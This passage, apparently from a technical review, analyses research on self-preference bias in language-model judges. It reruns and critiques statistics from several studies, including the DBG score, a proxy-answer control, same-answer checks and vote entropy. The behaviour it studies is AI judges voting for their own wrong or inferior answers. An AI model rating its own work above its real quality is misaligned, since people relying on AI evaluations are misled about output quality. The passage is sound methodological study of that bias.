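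Short reasoning lowered HSPP by about 20 points on mathematics and code but only 12 on MMLU. Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps more on tasks that require more of it. Poor judging would explain this pattern if it accounts for much of HSPP, since a judge can recheck a calculation or trace through a program but cannot work out a fact it never learned. But reasoning might also help a judge overcome a real preference for its own text, so the improvement is consistent with either explanation. Roytburg and colleagues later repeated the short-reasoning test with their control and found inconsistent effects.

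### A panel instead of an answer key

Many requests, such as those for advice or a translation, have no answer key, so Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues used their panel of three models in place of one. They chose judges from model families not on the panel and drew 500 examples from each of three datasets: AlpacaEval for helpfulness, TruthfulQA for truthfulness, and a set of German texts to translate into English.

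One comparison shows why an outside standard is useful. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct gave its own AlpacaEval answers 52.3% of the wins against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, while Llama gave them 50.0%. The panel gave Qwen's answers 54.5%, so by the panel's standard Qwen slightly underrated itself. Without the panel, the gap between the two models' verdicts would suggest mild self-preference by at least one of them.

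The DBG score fell steeply with model size, from 41.7% for Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct to 2.1% for the 14B model. Among models not trained to follow instructions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 21.6% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.4%. Results on the other two datasets followed a similar pattern, although some scores were much lower, such as Llama-3.1-8B's 2.5% on translation against Qwen2.5-7B.

Instruction training also made a large difference. On AlpacaEval, Llama-3.1-8B's DBG score was 25.6% without it and 0.2% with it. Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues conclude that self-preference already exists before this training, but poor judging could produce much the same result. The scores appear to come from pairing the two versions with each other, and the trained version gave itself 82.0% of the wins. Since its DBG score was close to zero, the panel must have given it about the same share, leaving about 18% for the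 untrained version. If the untrained version had judged at random, it would have given itself 50% of the wins, for a DBG score of about 32%. Its actual score of 25.6% is what one would expect from a judge only slightly better than chance.

Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues also tested three commercial models whose probabilities they couldn't obtain. All three changed their verdicts on more than 45% of examples when the answers swapped places. After the team removed those examples, Claude-3.5-Haiku chose its own answer in 96.6% of the rest, while the panel gave it a win rate of 88.0%. They treat this gap only as a sign of possible bias, and it may be weaker evidence than that, because the examples on which Claude was consistent probably had a clear winner. Since Claude usually won, its true win rate on those examples may well have been above 88.0%.

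Models trained to reason showed no clear advantage on the DBG score. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored 4.8% and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 2.6%. This is consistent with the lower HSPP of reasoning models, because a judge that reasons may also recognise more of its own good answers, and each additional correct vote for itself raises its DBG score.

### Are larger models more biased or less?

HSPP generally rose with a model's task accuracy, while the DBG score fell with its size. These results are compatible because HSPP covers only hard items, where the model deserves to lose, and the DBG score covers all items. Suppose a small model deserves to win 10 of 100 comparisons and votes at random. It gives itself 45 undeserved votes on its 90 hard items and misses 5 deserved votes on its 10 easy ones, for a surplus of 40 points. A large model deserves to win 90 comparisons, and it votes for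 itself on 8 of its 10 hard items and 85 of its 90 easy ones. Its 8 undeserved votes minus the 5 it misses leave a surplus of 3 points. The large model votes for itself on a higher share of its hard items (80% against 50%), but its surplus is smaller because it has far fewer hard items.

This explanation is arithmetically correct, but it doesn't fully reconcile the two studies. Roytburg and colleagues used Zhi-Yuan Chen's AlpacaEval data to calculate the rate of wrong self-votes on hard items alone. With Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as the opponent, the rate for Qwen2.5 fell from 49.8% at 0.5B to 41.4% at 3B, 24.9% at 14B and 22.3% at 32B. On these open-ended requests, larger models gave fewer inferior answers and were also less likely to vote for the ones they did give.

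They also repeated Wei-Lin Chen's tests. The table compares the original HSPP with the wrong self-vote rate from the repetition, before correction using the control.

| Qwen2.5 judge | MATH500: original | MATH500: repeated | MMLU: original | MMLU: repeated | MBPP+: original | MBPP+: repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 57.5% | 48.1% | 53.7% | 53.9% | 46.6% | 50.1% |
| 7B | 56.9% | 49.7% | 63.6% | 52.8% | 47.7% | 45.0% |
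| 14B | 59.5% | 35.7% | 68.4% | 60.0% | 53.6% | 25.8% |
| 32B | 71.0% | 49.1% | 76.0% | 67.6% | 50.2% | 15.3% |
| 72B | 86.2% | 54.1% | 73.5% | 62.0% | 62.7% | 25.8% |

MMLU is the only benchmark where the rate rises with model size in both studies, though it dips at 72B. In the repetition, the rate shows no steady trend on MATH500 and mostly falls on MBPP+. The original results for other model families are also mixed. Gemma-2-27B had a higher HSPP than Gemma-2-9B on MATH500 but a slightly lower one on MMLU and MBPP+.

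Some of the gap between 86.2% and 54.1% comes from the method. The repetition averaged probabilities, so a judge that gave its own answer a probability of 0.6 contributed 0.6 rather than a full vote. The weighting of opponents also matters. Roytburg and colleagues list rates for six of the seven opponents, and a plain average of those six would be 65.2%, well above the overall 54.1%. Equal weighting therefore seems to give too much influence to weak opponents, which supply few hard items and high rates. Across the whole repetition, Qwen2.5-72B had 20 hard items on MATH500, compared with 50 on MMLU and 45 on MBPP+.

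The evidence suggests that the type of question matters, but it doesn't support a general rule that larger models are more biased on hard items. A large model may still be wrong about facts, and rereading two answers won't correct that, but it can often detect a flaw in a program or a badly written reply.

### How far to trust the oracle

Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues compared their panel's preferences with those of human annotators on 100 AlpacaEval requests, using answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The panel preferred the larger model's answer in 66% of cases and the annotators in 63%, but the panel and annotators agreed on only 74 of the 100 requests.

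Some of that agreement would occur by chance. If two raters prefer the larger model 66% and 63% of the time but otherwise choose independently, they agree on about 54% of requests. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Here it is about 0.43, which is moderate. The experts in Zheng and colleagues' study agreed with each other on only 81% of their non-tied votes, so some of the 26 disagreements may be due to flaws in the human labels rather than the panel.

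The errors matter most on hard items. The panel counted 34 requests as losses for the 70B model. By the human labels, the 70B model actually won about a third of them. (The published figures allow 11 or 12, but they do not fit together exactly as whole numbers.)

The previous section described the same risk for GPT-4's human labels, and a general formula shows how quickly it grows with the win rate. Let a be a judge's true win rate and let m be the share of labels that are wrong, with the errors falling at random. True wins that the oracle marks as losses make up a·m of all items, and losses that it marks correctly make up (1 − a)(1 − m). The share of apparent hard items that are really easy is therefore

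f = a·m / (a·m + (1 − a)(1 − m)).

| Wrong labels (m) | True win rate 20% | True win rate 50% | True win rate 80% | True win rate 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 5% | 17% | 50% |
| 10% | 3% | 10% | 31% | 68% |
| 20% | 6% | 20% | 50% | 83% |

The measured wrong self-vote rate is then f·LSP + (1 − f)·ILSP. A perfect judge has an LSP of 1 and an ILSP of 0, so its measured rate is f. If it wins 80% of its comparisons and the oracle mislabels 10% of them, it appears to vote for its own worse answer 31% of the time. This error grows with the win rate, so mislabelling alone can make stronger models appear more likely to vote for their own worse answers.

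Wrong labels could explain much of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's 22.3% wrong self-vote rate. The panel gave it 60.2% of the wins against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. If 10% of the labels were wrong at random, about 16% of its apparent hard items would really have been wins, and votes on those items could account for up to 16 percentage points of the rate. The true effect of labelling errors is probably smaller, since a panel is most likely to mislabel close pairs, where the judge may well vote against itself too.

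Answer keys have fewer errors than panels, but the same calculation applies to them. If a model truly wins 97% of its decidable comparisons, a key with a 1% error rate would make about a quarter of its hard items false, because the model has so few real losses. Qwen2.5-72B has 20 hard items on MATH500, so about five of them would be false.

Roytburg and colleagues later measured how well the panel's members agreed with one another. The three pairwise kappas were 0.60, 0.61 and 0.68. Each member's kappa with the majority verdict was higher, from 0.77 to 0.84, partly because each member's own vote helps decide the majority. Agreement among models does not prove that they are right, since they often share mistakes. Kappas were higher among the models than between the panel and people, as one would expect if the models share some tastes that people do not, although the two checks used different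 sets of answers.

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) avoids this problem by using human scores as the baseline. Three models answered the same questions, and both people and model judges scored the answers. For each model family, the researchers took the scores from that family's own judges, subtracted the human scores to remove real differences in quality, and then subtracted any effect that judges from other families shared. They found no significant family preference, with remaining effects of +0.028 standard deviations for Sarvam-M, −0.035 for Qwen3 and −0.008 for Llama. These are averages over all answers, so they could hide a preference that appears only on hard items.

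The models in the two Chen studies date from 2024 and early 2025. A brief search turned up no study that repeats the answer-key test on models released in 2026. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* covers newer judges, but it compares them with one another rather than with an answer key. Repeating the test on stronger models would require harder questions, because a model that solves nearly all of MATH500 gives too few wrong answers to study.

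## Replacing the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer

If a judge votes for its own wrong answers half the time, it matters how often it would vote for another model's wrong answers to the same questions. To measure this, Roytburg and colleagues replaced the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer and kept the judge, the question and the reference model's answer the same. They call this control the Evaluator Quality Baseline.

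### Matching answers question by question

Suppose again that the judge wrote "Halifax" and the reference model wrote "Venice", which is correct. The experimenter looks through other models' answers to the same question and finds "Toronto" from one model and "Halifax" from another. Both answers are wrong, so both models are proxies for the judge on this question. The judge then compares each proxy's answer with the reference model's, in both orders, just as it did with its own.

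Let p_own be the judge's score for its own answer to one question, and p_proxy its score for the proxy's answer, with the reference model's answer as the alternative both times. The difference for that question is

Δs = p_own − p_proxy.

When a question has several proxies, the experimenter subtracts their average score from the score of the judge's own answer. If the judge gives its own answer, "Halifax", a probability of 0.7 and the two proxies' answers 0.6 and 0.4, then Δs is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. Excess self-preference is the mean of Δs over the hard items.

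A model can be the judge's proxy on any question that both got wrong, even if one is stronger than the other overall. A question that only the judge got wrong has no proxy, so it is left out.

Roytburg and colleagues use a one-sided paired t-test, which divides the mean difference by its standard error, √(Var(Δs)/N), where N is the number of differences. The null hypothesis is that the true mean difference is zero or negative. Pairing is the main strength of the design, because a confusing question raises the judge's votes for both its own answer and the proxy's, and subtracting one from the other removes the shared increase. Because the test is one-sided, a judge that clearly prefers other models' wrong answers gets a p-value near 1.

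### Four earlier studies, rerun

Roytburg and colleagues applied the control to four earlier studies, covering 16 models, nine datasets and, by their count, 37,448 comparisons. They reused Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues' tests with answer keys (MATH500, MMLU and MBPP+) and Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues' three datasets labelled by a panel of models. They also reran Panickssery and colleagues' comparisons of news summaries from CNN/DailyMail and XSUM, with GPT-5.2 deciding which summary was better. The fourth study, *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2025), used QuALITY, a multiple-choice test of reading comprehension.

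On MATH500, for example, Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answers 54.1% of the time and for proxies' wrong answers 34.1% of the time, an excess self-preference of 20.0 points. Most of its wrong self-votes therefore reflect how often it votes for any wrong answer, but a substantial share do not. The estimate is imprecise because N is only 20. The reported p-value of 0.00037 implies a standard error of about 5 points and a 95% confidence interval from roughly 10 to 30 points. The excess was positive against all six reference models with results, from 4.9 points against Mistral-7B to 38.8 against GPT-3.5-Turbo.

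Other judges gave very different results.

| Judge and test | Votes for own wrong or inferior answers | Votes for proxies' | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B, AlpacaEval | about 44% | about 21% | +22.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH500 | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, MBPP+ | 15.3% | 14.8% | +0.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 18.7% | 31.3% | −12.6 |
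| GPT-4, XSUM | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 |

The raw rate doesn't predict the excess well. GPT-4 and Gemma-2-9B have similar raw rates, but their excesses differ by 46 points. The control also changes which judges look worst. On MBPP+, Qwen2.5-72B had one of the lowest raw rates of the eleven judges (25.8%) and the highest excess (10.3 points).

Roytburg and colleagues give Llama-3.1-8B on AlpacaEval as an example of the same reshuffling. They say its rate fell from 49%, the highest, to 3.2%, but their detailed results contradict this. The model's raw rate against its four opponents ranged from 38.8% to 41.5%, which cannot average 49%, and its excess ranged from 5.2 to 14.8 points, which cannot average 3.2.

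### Where the 89.6% comes from

The headline result is that the control removes 89.6% of measured self-preference. For each judge and dataset, Roytburg and colleagues calculate how far the excess falls below the raw rate, as a percentage of the raw rate. For Qwen2.5-72B on MATH500 the fall is from 54.1 to 20.0, or 63.0%. Since the excess is the raw rate minus the proxy rate, this percentage is simply the proxy rate divided by the raw rate:

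relative reduction = votes for proxies' wrong answers ÷ votes for own wrong answers.

The main results have 54 rows, one for each combination of judge and dataset. Across the 50 rows outside the two news collections, judges voted for other models' wrong answers 89.6% as often as for their own, on an unweighted average. Adding the four news rows would raise the average to 93.5%.

When a judge prefers the proxies' answers to its own, its reduction exceeds 100%, which raises the average. Llama-3.2-3B's reduction on MMLU, for example, is 167.4%. Capping every reduction at 100% would lower the average to about 85%. The average also weights every row equally, so Qwen2.5-72B's 20 differences on MATH500 count as much as Llama-3.1-8B's 2,341 on QuALITY.

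The 89.6% is therefore a share of wrong votes, averaged over experiments, not a share of experiments or cases. But in their lay summary for the conference, Roytburg and colleagues describe it as the share of "reported instances" without true self-preference. According to the abstract on the same conference page, the results that remain significant cover 89.6% of the total "self-preference probability mass". The paper's conclusion that only 10.4% of the bias exceeds the control is closest to the calculation.

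Even the correct reading overstates how much bias has disappeared, because it counts every vote a judge casts for its own wrong answer as bias. If one judge votes for its own wrong answers 50% of the time and for proxies' 45%, and another judge's rates are 10% and 5%, both have an excess of 5 points. But the reduction is 90% for the first judge and 50% for the second. A high percentage may therefore mean only that the judges make many mistakes.

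The excess in points avoids this problem. Averaged over the eleven judges, the excess was 2.0 points on MATH500 (raw rate 39.4%), 6.9 on MMLU (49.1%) and 4.4 on MBPP+ (32.7%). These averages are small, but they include some judges with an excess of around 20 points and others with a negative excess.

### Counting the experiments

Roytburg and colleagues also report that 44% of the experiments show no bias or negative bias, and that 50% lose statistical significance. But in a recount of the 50 rows outside the news collections, the excess is zero or negative in 17 (34%), and 22 (44%) miss the usual threshold of p = 0.05. With the news rows included, the counts are 21 and 26 out of 54. The 28 of 54 that pass roughly match the abstract's statement that 51% of findings remain significant. The text has similar slips, such as saying that five of the eleven judges are at or below zero on MATH500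 when the results show seven.

Missing the threshold is not evidence that a judge is unbiased, particularly on MATH500, where Qwen2.5-7B narrowly missed it with an excess of 9.4 points (p = 0.051, N = 29). Llama-3.1-8B passed on MBPP+, but its excess of 1.0 point would hardly matter in practice.

The passing results may also be less certain than they look, because it is unclear what N counts. For Qwen2.5-0.5B on AlpacaEval, N is 1,476. The judge had only one opponent, and Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues drew only 500 requests from that dataset, so N can't be the number of questions. It probably counts each pairing of a question with a proxy, at about three proxies per question. But the method as described averages the proxies first, which would leave one difference per question. The values of N also add up to 23,399 rather than 37,448.

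If N does count pairings, the t-test treats three comparisons that share the judge's own vote as independent. In the worst case, where the three proxies always give the same result, the true standard error would be about 1.7 times the reported one. Most results with p below 0.0001 would remain significant, but borderline ones such as Llama-3.1-8B's on MBPP+ would not.

### A coin flip with a high score

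Qwen2.5-0.5B is the clearest case of noise that looked like self-preference. Its DBG score on AlpacaEval was 41.7%, but it voted for its own inferior answers 49.8% of the time and for proxies' inferior answers 50.0% of the time, an excess of −0.2 points.

A judge that picked answers at random would get the same DBG score if the panel's win rate for the model was about 8%. That 8% is an inference, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on it. If the panel gave the model anywhere from 3% to 15% of the wins, the model picked its own answer in 45% to 57% of comparisons.

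The p-value supports the same reading, because a mean difference of −0.2 points with p = 0.992 and N = 1,476 implies that individual differences typically varied by only about 3 points. Replacing the judge's answer with another model's therefore hardly changed the judge's vote. A judge that always picked the first answer shown would produce the same result once its votes were averaged over the two orders.

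The larger Qwen models faced the same opponent, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, on the same dataset.

| Qwen2.5 judge | Votes for own inferior answers | Votes for proxies' | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| 1.5B | 48.7% | 49.1% | −0.4 |
| 3B | 41.4% | 43.7% | −2.3 |
| 7B | 35.8% | 32.5% | +3.3 |
| 14B | 24.9% | 15.7% | +9.2 |
| 32B | 22.3% | 10.4% | +11.9 |

Larger models choose inferior answers less often, but the rate falls faster for other models' answers than for their own. The 32B model chose its own inferior answers more than twice as often as the proxies'. On MMLU, the Qwen judges' excess also rises with every increase in model size, from 2.8 points at 3B to 19.3 at 72B. The rise is uneven on MATH500 and MBPP+, though the 72B model has the highest excess on both. Roytburg and colleagues take this as support for earlier reports that larger models favour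 themselves more.

### Wrong by how much?

The control assumes that the judge's answer and the proxy's answer are equally bad. The oracle label shows only that both lost to the reference model's answer. One may be much worse than the other, and an unbiased judge would then vote more often for the better one.

The Bradley–Terry model shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the judge's own answer is slightly worse than the reference model's (δ = −0.5) and the proxy's answer is much worse (δ = −1.5). An unbiased judge votes for its own answer with probability σ(−0.5) = 0.38 and for the proxy's with probability σ(−1.5) = 0.18. The excess is about 20 points, as large as Qwen2.5-72B's on MATH500, even though this judge has no self-preference. If the two δ values are swapped, the excess is about −20 points.

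The negative results for GPT-4 probably arose in this way. Its proxies for news summaries were Llama-3.1-405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes-3-405B, all newer models that may well write better summaries than GPT-4. On XSUM, GPT-4 voted for their supposedly inferior summaries 70.0% of the time, which suggests that it often disagreed with GPT-5.2's labels too. An excess of −22.8 points therefore doesn't show that GPT-4 is biased against its own summaries, and could mask a mild preference for them.

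Chae and colleagues found similar negative gaps in newer judges before adjusting for quality. Grok 4.3 rated its own sets of story elements 0.67 points below other models' sets, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rated its own 0.90 points below. These raw gaps can arise simply because a model's own work is worse.

The same problem could also make the excess rise with model size. A small Qwen model's proxies are mostly better than it is, and a large one's are mostly worse. A judge with no bias towards its own answers, but some ability to detect quality, would therefore have a negative excess if it was small and a positive one if it was large. The AlpacaEval figures fit this pattern, except for the smallest models, which seem unable to detect quality at all. The mismatch may be smaller on tests with answer keys, but it doesn't vanish, because a solution with one slip in the last line is more convincing than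 a confused one, even though both are wrong.

Roytburg and colleagues recognise the risk, but argue that a much stronger proxy will share few failures with the judge and so supply few replacement answers. This argument doesn't cover a strong judge paired with a weak proxy, which fails often and so supplies many.

They also compared each judge's win rate with the average win rate of its proxies and found a correlation of 0.85, with points close to the line where the two are equal. (The caption of their chart gives an R² of 79%, which would mean a correlation of 0.89.) This is weaker support than it seems, because judge and proxies face the same reference model on the same dataset, and the strength of that opponent moves both win rates in the same direction. Even proxies chosen at random would show some correlation. Similar win rates also do not guarantee that the judge's and a proxy's losing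 answers to a particular question are equally bad.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) matches answers on quality directly. GPT-5-Chat-Latest and Gemini-2.5-Pro score every answer in steps of 0.25, and two answers to the same question count as equal if their average scores differ by no more than 0.25. Matching proxies to the judge's answers this way would reduce the problem of narrow and heavy losses, but it would also make the control depend on the preferences of the two scoring models.

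### Relatives among the proxies

A proxy may belong to the judge's own model family. If the judge also favours answers from that family, such proxies raise the proxy rate and lower the excess, so the control would understate self-preference. This matters most for the Qwen judges on AlpacaEval, because Roytburg and colleagues reused data from Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues, in which most of the models paired with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct were other Qwen models or models built on them.

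Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis without the judge's relatives and report only marginal changes. In one line of their comparison, the mean difference falls from 2.0 points with all proxies to −0.1 without relatives. The drop is small next to the spread of individual differences, which is over 20 points, but it removes the whole average effect. Hidden family preference would have raised the difference when relatives were removed. Removing them also changes the quality of the proxies, because relatives resemble the judge in ability as well as style.

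### The same wrong answer from another model

A positive excess can also arise because the judge believes its own answer is correct. A judge convinced that the answer is "Halifax" is less likely to vote for a proxy's "Toronto". Roytburg and colleagues therefore reran the answer-key tests using only proxies that gave the same final answer as the judge.

When both texts answer "Halifax", the judge's belief supports them equally, so belief alone predicts an excess of zero. Recognition and familiarity still predict a positive excess, because only one text is in the judge's own words. This comparison is the best available way to separate authorship from shared error, although it can't distinguish recognition from familiarity. The two texts may also reason differently, so the judge may vote for whichever argues better for Halifax.

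In a further check they used only the two proxies closest to the judge in overall accuracy, which addresses the mismatch in quality. The table shows the excess in points, averaged over MATH500, MMLU and MBPP+. The first column of figures is calculated from the main results, and the other three come from this check.

| Judge | Main results | All proxies | Same wrong answer | Two closest models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
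| Qwen2.5-3B | +0.3 | −2.7 | −3.5 | −0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +8.8 | +0.5 | −5.4 | −3.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +5.7 | +0.1 | −0.1 | +2.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | +10.0 | +11.6 | +11.8 | +3.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +16.5 | +12.8 | +7.9 | +7.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −6.0 | −5.2 | −4.8 | −6.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.1 | −5.6 | −1.9 | −3.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +3.9 | +0.8 | −3.1 | −3.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +9.5 | +4.4 | +13.5 | +2.1 |
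| Gemma-2-9B | −2.5 | −9.6 | −9.1 | −4.6 |
| Gemma-2-27B | +3.6 | −6.8 | −4.1 | +3.2 |

The "main results" and "all proxies" columns should agree, since both use every proxy, but for Gemma-2-27B they differ by more than 10 points. Weighting every opponent equally doesn't explain the gap, because that would make this judge's average about +2.3. It is safer to compare the check's columns with each other than with the main results.

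Roytburg and colleagues conclude that their findings hold under all the matching strategies, with the sign changing for only two models. But in the figures, the sign changes for three judges with the same-answer proxies and for three with the closest models, though the changes are mostly small.

Llama-3.3-70B (13.5 points), Qwen2.5-32B (11.8) and Qwen2.5-72B (7.9) keep a clear excess when the proxy gives the same wrong answer, each more than three standard errors above zero. A false belief about the final answer cannot explain these results, so they are the paper's strongest evidence that judges favour something about their own text. The excess is at or below zero for the other eight judges. Gemma-2-9B's −9.1 shows that wording or reasoning still affects votes when the answer is the same, in this case against the judge's own text.

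The check with the closest models gives weaker evidence for narcissism. Qwen2.5-32B's surplus drops to 3.9 points and Llama-3.3-70B's to 2.1, both within about one standard error of zero. Qwen2.5-72B's surplus is 7.9 points, the highest of eleven estimates, but only about two standard errors above zero. Part of the surplus in larger models may therefore have come from comparing them with weaker proxies. But these estimates are imprecise, and the closest models to a Qwen judge may include related models.

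The two restrictions still need to be applied together, using proxies that give the judge's own wrong answer and reason about as well as the judge does. The same-answer check removes only differences in belief, and the check with the closest models removes only differences in ability.

### Reasoning before the verdict, with the control

Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues found that judges voted less often for their own wrong answers when they wrote out their reasoning first. Roytburg and colleagues tested five judges with written reasoning and added the control. The table gives the averages over the five judges, calculated from the published rates.

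| Test | Raw rate, verdict only | Raw rate, with reasoning | Excess, verdict only | Excess, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 37.8% | 36.9% | +2.1 | +8.5 |
| MMLU | 56.3% | 60.2% | +12.8 | +2.7 |
| MBPP+ | 30.9% | 28.7% | +4.8 | +2.1 |

The large fall that Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues reported does not reappear in the raw rates. Roytburg and colleagues describe the results as inconsistent and say that reasoning increased self-preference on MMLU. The raw rate did rise for four of the five judges, but the excess, which is the measure they prefer, fell for all five. Llama-3.3-70B's excess fell from 23.3 points to 9.7, and Qwen2.5-7B's from 10.3 to −4.8. With reasoning, most judges accepted more wrong answers on MMLU, but their acceptance rates for their own wrong answers and another model's were closer together.

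On MATH500 the excess rose for three judges, most sharply for Qwen2.5-14B, from −2.8 to 18.4 points. A judge that works through a problem before voting may repeat the mistake it made when it first answered, and so accept its own solution and reject a proxy's different mistake. It would then favor its answer because it believes the answer is correct, rather than out of narcissism. The same-answer check could test for this, but Roytburg and colleagues report it only for verdicts without reasoning.

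The two conditions may not cover the same questions. On MMLU, N is 58 for Llama-3.3-70B without reasoning and 591 with it, and N rises similarly for the other four judges. Without an explanation for this difference, the direction of these changes is more informative than their size.

### Related controls and newer judges

A search found no replies to the paper or direct replications. The nearest independent parallel is *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026), which tested twelve newer judges, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each judge saw one output at a time and decided whether it met each item on a checklist. The items are objective. IFEval has instructions that a program can verify, such as avoiding commas, and LiveCodeBench has unit tests for code.

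Pombal and colleagues measure how often the judge passes items that an output actually failed. They divide this rate for the judge's own outputs by the average rate for outputs from models outside the judge's family. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

On IFEval the ratios ran from 0.98 to 1.47, and they report that only two were significantly above 1. On LiveCodeBench most judges' ratios were significantly above 1, and GPT-5's reached 20.15. Dividing 1 by each ratio puts these results on the same scale as the 89.6%. The average over the twelve judges is then 89% on IFEval, close to that figure, and 68% on LiveCodeBench, where GPT-5's own result is 5%.

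General carelessness doesn't easily explain GPT-5's ratio, since 97% of its verdicts on that benchmark were correct. But a ratio can be very large when the rate in its denominator is tiny. The ratio also compares failures on different items. A model that programs well fails mainly on subtle points, which any judge would find harder to spot than a weak model's blunders. Pombal and colleagues say that the bias remains when they control for item difficulty and judge quality. Even so, a model that misread a task when writing the program may misread it again when checking, and so approve the program because it believes the program is correct.

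Their confidence intervals are probably too narrow as well. The benchmark has 5,685 tests for 177 problems, or about 32 per problem. The intervals treat each test as independent evidence, but one faulty program can fail many tests for the same reason.

Pombal and colleagues also found much stronger self-preference on IFEval when judges compared answers in pairs than when they used checklists or gave single scores. Roytburg and colleagues reran only pairwise experiments, so their excess figures may not apply to judges that score one answer at a time.

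Other designs keep the text the same and change the judge, which removes the problem of unequal proxies. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) offered four mid-tier models program-verified corrections to their own drafts, and offered the same kind of correction to a fresh model that had not written the draft. The gap in acceptance was −5.1 points (95% interval −12.9 to +2.7), so the study found no self-preference but could not exclude an effect of up to about 13 points. When the models rejected a good correction to their own draft, 97% of their stated reasons concerned supposed flaws in the correction.

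*The Judge Is Not Impartial* also keeps the answer fixed but changes the judge, and it found a bias in every judge. The size of the bias did not follow the quality of the models' answers, which counts against a simple rule that better models favour themselves more. However, two judges can also disagree about an answer because one of them knows less about the subject. Roytburg and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the same judge throughout, but they then need another answer that is exactly as bad.

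## How undecided the votes are on easy and hard questions

A judge that gives its own wrong answers an average probability of 0.5 may be unsure on every question, or it may vote firmly for its own answer half the time and firmly against it the other half. The wrong self-vote rate is the same in both cases, so Roytburg and colleagues also looked at how undecided the individual votes were.

### Indecision in bits

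Vote entropy measures how undecided a vote is, from 0 bits for a certain vote to 1 bit for a coin flip. If p is the probability that the judge votes for a particular answer, the binary entropy is

H₂(p) = −p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p).

A probability of 0.5 gives an entropy of 1 bit, 0.8 gives 0.72 bits and 0.95 gives 0.29 bits. Entropy changes slowly around 0.5 and quickly near 0 and 1. Moving from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers it by only 0.03 bits, while moving from 0.95 to 0.99 lowers it by 0.21 bits.

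Average entropy also loses some detail. An average of 0.5 bits could mean that every vote had a probability near 0.89 or 0.11, or that half the votes were coin flips and the other half were certain.

### The judge's own answers and the proxies'

For each judge and dataset, Roytburg and colleagues calculated the average entropy of the judge's votes on hard items, once for its own answers and once for proxies' answers to the same questions. The two averages correlate at 0.85, so judges that were undecided about their own wrong answers were usually also undecided about other models' wrong answers. Roytburg and colleagues argue that narcissism is unlikely to cause this uncertainty, since it remains when a proxy's answer replaces the judge's own.

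The result supports the idea that indecision comes from the judge and the question more than from authorship. It is much weaker evidence on whether a judge favours itself, because entropy is symmetric, so votes of 0.2 and 0.8 both score 0.72 bits. Three invented judges show how much self-preference entropy can fail to detect.

| Judge | Vote for own wrong answer | Vote for proxy's wrong answer | Entropy, own | Entropy, proxy | Excess (points) |
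|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 40 |
| Second | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 60 |
| Third | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 90 |

All three strongly favour themselves, yet their two entropies are identical and correlate perfectly. Real judges are much less extreme, but a small preference is also hard to see because the entropy curve is so flat near 0.5. If a judge gives proxies' wrong answers 0.5 and its own 0.57, its entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.986. That 7-point preference is about the average excess on MMLU, and it would barely show on a chart of entropies.

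Some judges are more decisive than others, whatever they are judging, and this alone would produce a high correlation between the two entropies across judges. The correlation also ignores any constant difference, so it would still be perfect if every judge were 0.2 bits more certain about its own answers than about proxies'. Comparing the two entropies question by question within each judge would be a better test, although it would still not show which answer the judge preferred.

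A judge that is undecided on hard questions can still have a self-preference on them. In the Bradley–Terry model described earlier, a fixed preference for its own answer shifts a judge's vote most when it sees no difference in quality. A slight liking for familiar wording could therefore most easily sway a judge that has no idea which answer is right. The relevant measure is still the difference between the judge's votes for its own answers and its votes for proxies' answers.

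### Position bias that looks like doubt

Because s_J averages the two orders of presentation, a judge that consistently picks the answer in the same position can have the same entropy as one that picks at random.

The two cases are easy to separate if the votes for each order are available. The entropy of the average vote equals the average entropy of the two votes plus a remainder, and the remainder measures how much the vote depends on order. The second row of the table uses the votes from the three-cities example in the first section.

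| Own answer first | Own answer second | Average vote | Entropy of the average | Average of the two entropies | Remainder due to order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |

In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) show that reading probabilities from the first token can make this problem worse. They asked five small judges for a one-character verdict and compared two ways of obtaining it. The first method took whichever verdict had the higher probability at the first token, even if the judge would have started with some other word. The second let the judge write freely and then looked for the verdict in the text. On JudgeBench, a set of mostly technical comparisons, three Qwen3 judges would have begun with something other than a verdict on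 12% to 49% of pairs.

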